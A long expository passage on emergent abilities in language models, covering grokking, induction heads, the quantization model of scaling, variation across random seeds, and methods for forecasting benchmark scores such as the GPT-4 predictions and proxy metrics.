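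This is good evidence against the claim that all thresholds come from the metric. But Du and colleagues found that scores began to improve at the loss threshold and then climbed gradually, with no sudden jump. They also did not test continuous metrics on the mathematics problems, which are usually scored on whether the final answer is exactly right.

It is also uncertain how general the threshold is. Du and colleagues checked their main finding on Llama, using six benchmarks of factual questions and common sense, but these did not include the four benchmarks with thresholds. The value of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokens. Splitting the text into tokens differently would change the loss even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

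### Explaining a curve after the fact

Finding a smooth curve behind a jump is easier than predicting the jump. Wei and colleagues had smooth loss curves for six BIG-bench tasks, but couldn't use them to predict the scale at which the usual scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues' tests on language models also used existing models.

Forecasting exact match requires an accurate estimate of p for a model that nobody has trained yet, and small errors in p matter more as answers get longer. For an answer of 100 tokens, exact match is 13% if p is 0.98 and 37% if p is 0.99, so an error of 0.01 in p can change the forecast almost threefold.

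Hu and colleagues made their forecast in advance, so at least some of these abilities are predictable over small increases in scale, but their formula failed on some tasks. Forecasts for multiple-choice questions have often failed even when the loss on the correct answer was predictable. Du and colleagues' threshold can be used to predict when a new ability will appear only if it is already known, and nobody can work it out from scores that are still flat.

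### How the dispute stands

Recent publications still disagree about the jumps. *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, treats Wei and colleagues' work as a rigorous account of a phase transition in language models. That overstates what they showed, because they used "phase transition" more loosely than physicists do, to mean a dramatic change that no one would have foreseen from smaller systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as appearing suddenly, then calls the suddenness contested and presents Schaeffer and colleagues' argument.

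People also often describe the Stanford paper as a stronger denial of emergence than it is. ReFORM Reading Group's discussion slides, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), summarise its answer to whether emergent abilities are real as "no". Schaeffer himself told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". But the paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some earlier claims appear to be mirages. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

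Berti and colleagues conclude in their survey that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all of them. Following Krakauer and colleagues, they also ask for evidence of a new mechanism inside the network, and they argue that a steep curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested for such a mechanism.

The two original papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues found that the loss improved gradually on tasks whose scores seemed to jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced steep rises in GPT-3's exact-match scores on arithmetic. Both sides can therefore accept that a score may rise steeply while the model's probabilities improve smoothly. They can also accept that a threshold depends on the model family and the test, and that getting a whole answer right still matters in practice, even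 with a better metric.

Researchers still disagree about how many jumps reflect a sudden change in the model, and curves of average scores may not settle this. Berti and colleagues point to experiments in which models of the same size, trained with different random seeds, fell into two groups, one with a given ability and one without it. Averaging over the seeds could give a smooth curve even if each model either had the ability or lacked it.

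## Sudden learning inside the network

An average over random seeds can hide jumps because an ability can appear suddenly in more than one way. In a jump over training time, one network improves sharply between two moments of its training. In a jump over scale, a large finished model succeeds where a smaller one fails. In a split between seeds, models that are identical except for their random seeds perform differently.

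Sudden learning during training can produce both differences between otherwise identical models and jumps across model sizes. Suppose every model learns a skill abruptly, at a moment that depends partly on luck, and training always stops after 100,000 steps. A model that learns the skill at step 80,000 will finish with it, but an otherwise identical model that needed 120,000 steps won't. If larger models tend to learn earlier, more of them will finish with the skill, and a graph with one model per size will probably show a jump somewhere.

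### A plateau in a linear network

Abrupt learning doesn't require an activation function. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations of gradient descent for linear networks with several layers. Their simplest case comes down to two weights. The first layer multiplies the input by a and the second multiplies the result by b, so the output is ab times the input. If the right output is s times the input, training has to bring ab to s. With an error of ½(s − ab)², gradient descent in small steps gives

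τ·da/dt = b(s − ab)
τ·db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is a unit of time that gets longer as the steps get smaller. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight. When both are near zero, neither can move much, however large the error.

Suppose a and b start equal, which is roughly right for small random weights. They then stay equal. Writing u for the product ab, the rate of change of u is a·db/dt + b·da/dt, which gives

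τ·du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The time that u takes to go from u₀ to u₁ is therefore

t = (τ/2s) · ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))]

The table uses this formula with s = 1. The first row uses the equation for one layer, which has s − u in place of 2u(s − u), and the last row uses the equation for three layers, which has 3u^(4/3)(s − u) instead.

| Layers of weights | Starting value of u | Time to reach half strength | Time from 10% to 90% |
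|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.7τ | 2.2τ |
| 2 | 0.001 | 3.5τ | 2.2τ |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 6.9τ | 2.2τ |
| 3 | 0.001 | 9.1τ | 2.0τ |

A second layer adds a long delay before the rise, which makes the rise look sudden, but the rise itself takes as long as it does with one layer. Starting a thousand times closer to zero doubles the delay and leaves the rise unchanged.

The network is learning throughout the wait. While u is small, it doubles about every 0.35τ, but the error hardly changes because it depends on 1 − u. When u grows tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, the error falls by less than 2%. A plot of the logarithm of u would rise steadily while the error curve stayed nearly flat.

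Under suitable assumptions about the inputs and starting weights, larger linear networks behave like many separate copies of this system. Each copy links one input pattern to one output pattern, and s measures the link's strength in the data. The network learns stronger links first. If all links start at 0.001, those with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 in the data reach half those strengths at 1.0τ, 1.9τ and 3.5τ.

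Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in one network with an S-shaped activation function, but they warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem. Their equations show that gradient descent can produce a plateau followed by a rapid rise without a threshold in the scoring or a sudden event in the data.

### Grokking

In the linear network, the error on the training examples itself plateaus. A stranger delay occurs when a network fits its training examples almost perfectly but only much later begins to succeed on new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *Grokking* and studied it in a small two-layer transformer.

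One of their tasks was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3. The network trained on half of the possible equations and was tested on the rest. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the test equations barely improved for the first 100,000 steps, and came close to 100% only after nearly a million.

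The delay was longest when the network had barely enough data to learn the rule. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, removing 1% of the data made the median wait 40% to 50% longer when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table. With plenty of data, the scores on training and test equations rose roughly together. For some operations, the network memorised the training equations but never learned the rule.

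In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network was doing during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and then reverse-engineered the trained network.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. If 113 numbers sit evenly around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past the top takes care of the wrapping. For numbers x and y and each candidate answer z, the network in effect computes

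cos(2πk(x + y − z)/113)

which equals 1 when z is right. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998, too close to 1 to tell apart easily. The network therefore adds up the results for five values of k, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. The loss rose sharply when they removed any of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those frequencies.

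They could then measure how well the network would have done at each point in training with the five frequencies alone. They called this measure the restricted loss. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | begins to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling |

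The circular arithmetic was therefore forming for 8,000 epochs while the usual curves showed no sign of it. A second measure supports this. When the researchers removed only the five frequencies, the loss on the training pairs rose steadily over the same period, so the network was relying more and more on arithmetic even for pairs it had memorised. On new pairs, the memorised answers presumably acted as noise that the partly formed arithmetic couldn't overcome. The drop came as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removed the memorised answers.

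Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure towards simplicity. But the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be necessary in every set-up.

Calculating the restricted loss also requires knowing which five frequencies the finished network uses, so Nanda and colleagues could do it only after the jump. They acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

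Grokking also occurs outside modular arithmetic, and even outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in tasks like those of Power's group. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression. It is less clear how closely grokking is related to the jumps in large language models. In grokking, a network first memorises a small set of examples that it is trained on thousands of times, whereas a language model is typically trained on most of its text only once or a few times.

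### Induction heads

A sudden change also occurs early in the ordinary training of language models. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention steps side by side, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Okonkwo" and later "Mrs" again, such a head makes "Okonkwo" more probable as the next word.

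This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Okonkwo" records that "Mrs" came just before. At the second "Mrs", the later head, called the induction head, finds the position that records "Mrs" as the previous token and raises the score of "Okonkwo" as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text.

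Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Models with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed, the loss curve showed a bump, and the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this improvement by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th.

Induction heads and the improvement could appear at the same time without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues ran experiments to test the link. When they changed the transformer's design in a way that shifted when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. When they switched off induction heads in small models, the models lost much of their ability to use earlier text. For large models they had mainly correlational evidence, which they rated as only medium support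 for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

The two heads resemble the two weights in the linear network. The later head needs the earlier head's record of the preceding tokens, and that record doesn't help with this task until the later head uses it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found that the loss dropped suddenly as the circuit formed in small transformers trained from scratch, and that accuracy ended at 99.99%. The first-layer heads had already lowered the loss somewhat by other means.

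Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified case mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Although the transformer had many parameters, movement in only three directions in parameter space accounted for how the induction head formed. The time it took to emerge grew as the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the time.

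### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Scaling laws are smooth, even though abrupt learning of skills might be expected to make the average loss fall in visible steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. The frequencies with which skills are useful follow a power law.

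Suppose the k-th most common skill is the one that matters for a share pₖ of tokens, where

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / Z

with α positive and Z chosen so that the shares add up to 1. A token has loss A if the network has the relevant skill and a higher loss B if it doesn't. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

L = A + (B − A)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

When n is large, the sum of the remaining shares is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1)/Z from n onwards, which is n^(−α)/(αZ). Therefore

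L ≈ A + (B − A)·n^(−α)/(αZ)

which is a power law with a floor at A.

With α = 1, for example, a network with 10 skills lacks the skill needed for 5.8% of tokens, and a network with 100 lacks it for 0.6%. Learning the 101st skill removes the extra loss on only about 0.006% of tokens, so the drop in average loss would be too small to notice.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size, and the loss falls with size as a power law with exponent α. If a network must see some minimum number of examples of each skill, the exponent for data is α/(α + 1). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on the argument in a scaling law for training on limited text.

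Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that fits these assumptions. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network had to compute the parity (XOR) of three particular bits out of 100. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the data.

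The results on real text were more mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in several sizes of Pythia, a family of public language models from the research group EleutherAI. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on more than one skill. That may be right, but it is hard to refute, because enough small steps can imitate any smooth curve. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one run per size, so even the sharp drops could have been chance differences between training runs.

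They also tried to find the skills directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters the training algorithm would adjust to predict them better. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the prediction.

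*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. It also cautions that a sudden improvement on one task could reflect one new reusable skill or several partial skills learned at the same time.

### One task, hundreds of seeds

Most graphs of ability against scale show one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each size, identical except for their random seeds. The transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answer written backwards and markers to help line up the digits. The test used 40-digit numbers, so a model had to apply the method to longer problems than any in its training data.

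At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of models in the successful group and the average score generally rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

A simple example shows how a gradual change can look sudden. Suppose a successful model scores 90 and a failed one scores 0, and at five increasing sizes the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many seeds rises in a straight line: 9, 27, 45, 63 and 81. A researcher who trains only one model at each size will see only scores of 0 or 90. About 57% of the time, the scores will make one clean jump from 0 to 90, at a size that varies between researchers. In most other cases, the scores will go up and down.

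Scoring by exact match could have created the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure with no cut-off. The models still formed two groups.

A real threshold did appear, but at a smaller model size than the jump in the most common score. Hardly any two-layer models could handle the longer numbers, but a group of successful models appeared as soon as a third layer was added. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. A researcher who trained only one three-layer model could easily have seen it fail and placed the threshold too high.

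Random variation between training runs can make larger models look worse. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, the average score fell and then rose as models got wider. Among the models that succeeded, the average rose throughout, so the dip came from a change in how many succeeded.

### Two groups on an exam

Training large models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so for their experiments on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output matrix with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random numbers each time.

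| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Result |
|---|---|
| 5% | most models scored near 0% |
| 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| more than 20% | all models around or above 25% |

A model that scores near 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, is failing to answer with one of the four letters. The split at 10% therefore mostly reflects whether a model has learned the exam's format. Only models well above 25% had also recovered knowledge of the subjects.

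The two groups remained when the researchers measured the loss on the correct answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the models formed a single group (p < 0.001). But the models' training loss formed one smooth cluster, so models with similar average loss could perform completely differently on the exam. This is strong evidence, at least for this task, against the view that continuous metrics always remove jumps.

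It is weaker evidence about how language models normally acquire abilities. All 80 models shared the same original training, apart from the parts the researchers had replaced, and they were relearning a format that the original model already knew. A larger version, with 1.5 billion parameters, reliably relearned the format with 10% MMLU questions. The paper gives the number of seeds for this version as 20 in one passage and 80 in another.

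Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct in English, or moving the first auxiliary verb. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the second gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Models with three layers typically followed the correct rule about 70% of the time. Models with six layers were more consistent, and most always followed the correct rule, but some never did.

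### What changes at the moment of learning

Zhao's group compared finished models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when models acquire an ability during training, and what changes inside them, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The public files include copies of each model saved throughout training, mostly 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000.

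In one test, the prompt contained a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten models at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, and larger ones learned it earlier on average. The results were similar in three other tests, which involved repeating the end of a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people had received something.

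The probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time and then shot up between one saved copy and the next. This measure has no cut-off, so the scoring can't have created the jump. The jump happened within about 1,000 steps, or less than 1% of the training run, but the saved copies are too far apart to show whether it was gradual on a finer scale. Each test used a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually.

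Some attention heads changed at the same moment. In the copying test, one head spread its attention almost evenly over the text before the jump. Afterwards it attended to the previous token, and another head attended to the token to be copied.

To test whether these patterns caused the new ability, the researchers ran the prompt through the first copy of the model that got it right and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then imposed these patterns on the previous copy, which had failed, without changing its parameters. Imposing only the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads recovered most of the improvement.

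This is better evidence than a coincidence in time, although the researchers selected the heads by how much they helped on that same prompt, which favours a positive result. The test also shows that the rest of the earlier model was nearly ready before the jump, because its unchanged parameters could already use the right attention patterns.

### Why attention patterns are hard to find

Nobody knows the correct attention pattern for ordinary English, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed tasks with known correct patterns. In one, the input was 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits was the parity of three particular input bits. As a one-layer transformer trained on this task, its loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. Each drop came when the model learned which three bits determined one of the outputs. In the drop that the researchers examined closely, two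 heads narrowed their attention to the relevant bits at the same time.

Knowing two of the three bits still gives only a 50% chance of guessing their parity, because the third bit is equally likely to leave it unchanged or reverse it. A model that has found two of the right bits therefore gets almost no reward for that progress. The task itself causes this plateau, whatever the scoring rule.

When the researchers pushed the heads towards the right bits from the start, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned the task almost at once. Finding those bits was therefore the difficult part, and the calculation afterwards was easy.

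In the other task, the model had to continue the history of a one-row cellular automaton, like Rule 110 but with four possible values per cell. Different examples followed different rules, so the model also had to infer the rule. Longer rows led to longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When its attention was pushed in the right direction, it got past the plateau in about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row.

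More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the right pattern separately, so a model with more heads is likely to find it sooner. That would partly explain why larger models learn earlier. But extra layers helped only on the automaton task and made the parity task harder.

### Whether these are phase transitions

Many of these researchers use the terms "phase change" or "phase transition". The formation of induction heads qualifies if these terms mean only a rapid change after which the network works differently. Researchers can also briefly describe the new internal mechanism, and Krakauer and colleagues require such a description before they call a sudden change emergent.

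Physicists use the term "phase transition" more strictly, for a change that occurs at a particular value of a control variable and becomes sharper as the system gains parts, as in the freezing of hard spheres. Training time is not a control variable in this sense. A graph of loss against training time shows how a system moves towards its final state, like a graph of a pond freezing overnight. A rapid drop in loss doesn't establish that the final state depends sharply on any variable.

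The linear network's learning curve is smooth, and its rise always takes 2.2τ. The rise lasts 64% as long as the wait for half strength when the starting value is 0.001, and 32% as long when it is 0.000001. As the starting value approaches zero, the rise shrinks relative to the wait, and in the limit it would look perfectly sharp. This limit depends on how close the weights start to an unstable balance, not on how many parts the network has. Grokking in Nanda and colleagues' network also came from a gradual underlying change, and they say they lack a notion of criticality that could predict when it will happen.

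In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a successful group appears at three layers. This comes closer to a phase transition, because depth is a control variable and the final results change in kind. Having two groups at the same setting also resembles the coexistence of fluid and crystal. But depth can only change by whole layers, so the experiment can't show how sharp the change is.

A better test would vary something continuous, such as the share of exam questions in the training data, and check whether the switch from failure to success gets steeper as models get larger. Physicists look for the same steepening as they simulate more particles. Zhao and colleagues found that the larger Qwen model needed a smaller share of exam questions to succeed, but they tested too few mixtures to show whether the switch was also steeper. Until someone shows this steepening for a language model's ability,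 calling the switch a "phase transition" is an analogy.

### From small models to the largest ones

There is less evidence about causes for larger models. Nanda and colleagues fully explained a one-layer network. Baherwani and colleagues intervened only in models with up to 410 million parameters, and they say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. The companies that train the largest models can't afford to repeat a run 80 times, and they can't tell from a single run whether another seed would have ended in a different group.

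The results from small models give some reason to expect that chance matters less in large ones, at least for simple skills. All ten Pythia models with 160 million parameters learned to copy a string, so a model thousands of times larger will almost certainly learn to do it too. Chance would matter mainly for skills that a model is barely large enough to learn. It is unknown whether difficult skills that today's models can barely learn depend on chance as copying did at 31 million parameters.

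The variation in scores between seeds also depends on how many skills a test requires. Suppose a benchmark draws equally on 100 separate skills, and a model has an independent 50% chance of learning each one. The standard deviation of its score between seeds is 5 points. If every question depends on the same skill, the standard deviation is 50 points. A broad exam can therefore give steady scores while a narrow ability, such as exploiting one kind of software flaw, varies from run to run. MMLU covers 57 subjects, but scores in the Qwen experiment depended on a shared skill because every question required the same answer format.

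Developers of large models can also add a skill without making the model larger. In the Qwen experiment, a model of fixed size went from almost always failing to almost always succeeding when the share of exam questions was raised from 5% to more than 20%. Two large models with the same parameter count may therefore differ in an ability because one developer added the relevant examples, because one run was luckier, or both. Readers can't tell which from the published scores alone.

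## What can and cannot be forecast about a language model

Developers would like to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it, but some things are much easier to forecast than others. The final loss is the easiest. A broad index that combines many benchmarks is harder, and the score on a single benchmark is harder still. It is even harder to forecast when a model will first have a given ability, such as finding serious software flaws without help. Behaviour that nobody has thought to test is the hardest, because there are no scores to extrapolate.

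Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a large model's loss on a broad range of text is predictable, but its specific abilities, the inputs people will give it and the outputs it will produce are not. They thought this combination affected how companies behave. Companies have good reason to build larger models quickly, because the loss falls predictably and useful abilities tend to come with it. But it is hard to anticipate what will happen when people use the models, because nobody knows in advance which abilities a model will have.

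### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI made two kinds of forecast for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The first was of the model's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers fitted a power law to the losses of much smaller models and extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. They measured the loss on code from OpenAI's codebase that they had kept out of the training data. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately.

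The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems marked by running the model's programs. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Before GPT-4's training ended, they recorded a prediction for each group, based on models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. Five of the six predictions were good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

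The researchers predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress is measurable even when small models rarely succeed. But the average logarithm doesn't determine the average pass rate. Pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems have the same average logarithm as 30% on both, though the average pass rate is 50% in the first case and 30% in the second. The method also fails for problems that small models never solve, where a forecast would be most useful, because zero has no logarithm.

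### When larger models do worse

Extrapolation can even get the direction of a trend wrong. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) presents tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, collected through a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize. In one task, Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90% chance of winning $50 and a 10% chance of losing $10 gains $44 on average, so taking it is a good decision even if the person loses.

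The prompt for this task begins with solved examples in which good decisions always turn out well and bad ones turn out badly. A model can therefore learn the wrong rule, that a decision was good if the person won. This rule gives the wrong answer on the test questions. One plausible explanation for the decline is that larger models were better at picking up the rule but still not good enough to work out the odds.

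GPT-4 did better than the smaller models, although a curve fitted to their scores would have predicted that it would do worse.

### From compute to loss to a score

Many forecasters first use a scaling law to predict a model's loss from its training compute, then use a second curve to predict its benchmark score from the loss. Meta did this for its Llama 3 models, using the loss on the correct answers and an S-shaped second curve.

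The second step can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test follows the curve

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(20(L − 0.8)))

where L is the loss. If the first step predicts a loss of 0.80, the forecast is 62.5%. If the true loss turns out to be 0.75, the score will be 80%, and if it is 0.85, the score will be 45%.

The second curve is also hard to identify before scores start to rise. At a loss of 1.0, the curve above gives a score of 26.3%, and changing the 0.8 in its formula to 0.7 gives 25.2%. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a researcher couldn't tell the two curves apart at that loss. At a loss of 0.8, however, the original curve gives 62.5% and the changed one gives 34%.

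Models with the same loss may also have different abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on general web text. The correlation between this ranking and the models' ranking on six difficult benchmarks was only 0.36, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But these models came from different families and had different further training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if their size and design differ. Loss is therefore a good guide to ability within a series of models trained on the same data, but a poor one for comparing models from different companies.

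### Probability on the wrong options

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the unpredictability of multiple-choice test scores to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options.

In the example below, the correct answer is A:

| Case | A | B | C | D | Loss on A | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
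| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.20 | right |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.20 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 | wrong |

The first two cases have the same loss on the correct answer but get different marks. Suppose a small model is in case 2 and a larger one is in case 3. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer, but it is still wrong because the most probable wrong option has gained probability too.

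When the four probabilities add up to 1, the answer is certain to be right if A has more than 0.5 and certain to be wrong if A has less than 0.25. Between those values, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. Even a perfectly accurate scaling law for the probability of the correct answer isn't enough to predict the result in these cases, because a forecaster would also need to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale on each question.

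### Predicting the score directly

Lourie and colleagues also cite their earlier finding, from 2025, that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Later that year, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their team at Apple skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute. Their formula is

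−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the accuracy, C the compute, and A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark. This is the formula that Hu and colleagues used for success rates, with compute in place of the number of parameters. If α is about 0.3, ten times the compute halves −ln Q. A model that scores 6% would then reach 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% with successive tenfold increases. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

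The researchers did 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested the models on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the curves to runs that used up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as many. The predictions were off by an average of 4.7% of the true score. The errors were largest on two benchmarks that require longer answers, at about 10% for grade-school mathematics and 13% for one of the programming tests.

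On the same runs, the average error was 2.0% for the direct method and more than 6% for the two-step methods. The paper doesn't explain why the direct method's error is 4.7% elsewhere. The 2.0% figure is close to the average for the six multiple-choice tests alone, so the comparison may cover mainly those.

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger two-step error to compounding, since a mistake in the first step carries into the second. But on average their two-step curves also fitted the smaller models less closely, so compounding may not fully explain the error.

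The main limitation is that they fitted each curve only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, so the method can predict further improvement only after scores have begun to rise. The curves also depend on the training data. A second series of models, trained on web text without the added code and mathematics, still scored no better than guessing on the code and mathematics tests.

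### Reading an expert's solution

A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict much of a correct solution, token by token. Patel and colleagues use this to get information from models whose benchmark scores are still flat. They give the model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token. One measure, for example, is whether the expert's token is among the model's five most probable ones. Combining 10 measures with 8 ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 possible "proxy metrics".

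The researchers tested these as forecasting tools on saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters. They used the first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 from compute.

Results on individual benchmarks varied a lot around the average. The proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues call their forecasts comparable on the others, but on one of them, OpenBookQA, the proxy forecast was off by 6.9 points while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. All ten forecasts were also for a single training run. Predicting how one model will change with more training may be easier than predicting what a larger model will do.

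On harder reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues showed that they could extrapolate the proxy metrics to about four times the compute, but they did not forecast accuracy.

The method is more impressive for comparisons, such as predicting which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best model with a billion parameters. The best proxy metric identified the better of two collections more than 85% of the time, using tiny models and about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute. Doing as well with ordinary benchmark scores would take about 10,000 times as much compute. Ranking is easier than forecasting a score because an error that affects every collection equally leaves the order unchanged.

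### How small the test models can be

Lourie and colleagues asked whether very small models can forecast the loss of larger ones. They fitted scaling laws to models with between 4 and 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The results depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned the training settings, such as the size of each step. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they couldn't see a usable scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

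Small models need more tuning because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a handful of settings may therefore mistake the effects of bad tuning for unpredictability.

Extrapolating much further than this is risky even with perfect tuning. The curves 2C^(−0.05) and 1 + C^(−0.115) have floors of 0 and 1, but they never differ by more than 0.016 as C goes from 1 to 100, so measurements in that range would barely distinguish them. At C = 1,000,000, they differ by 0.2. Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in practice. When they repeated their fits with fresh samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it, mainly because the estimated floors varied so much.

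| Forecast | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, programming problems | at least 1,000 times the compute | good on five of six groups |
| Krajewski and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | up to 6.7 times the compute | average error of 4.7% of the score |
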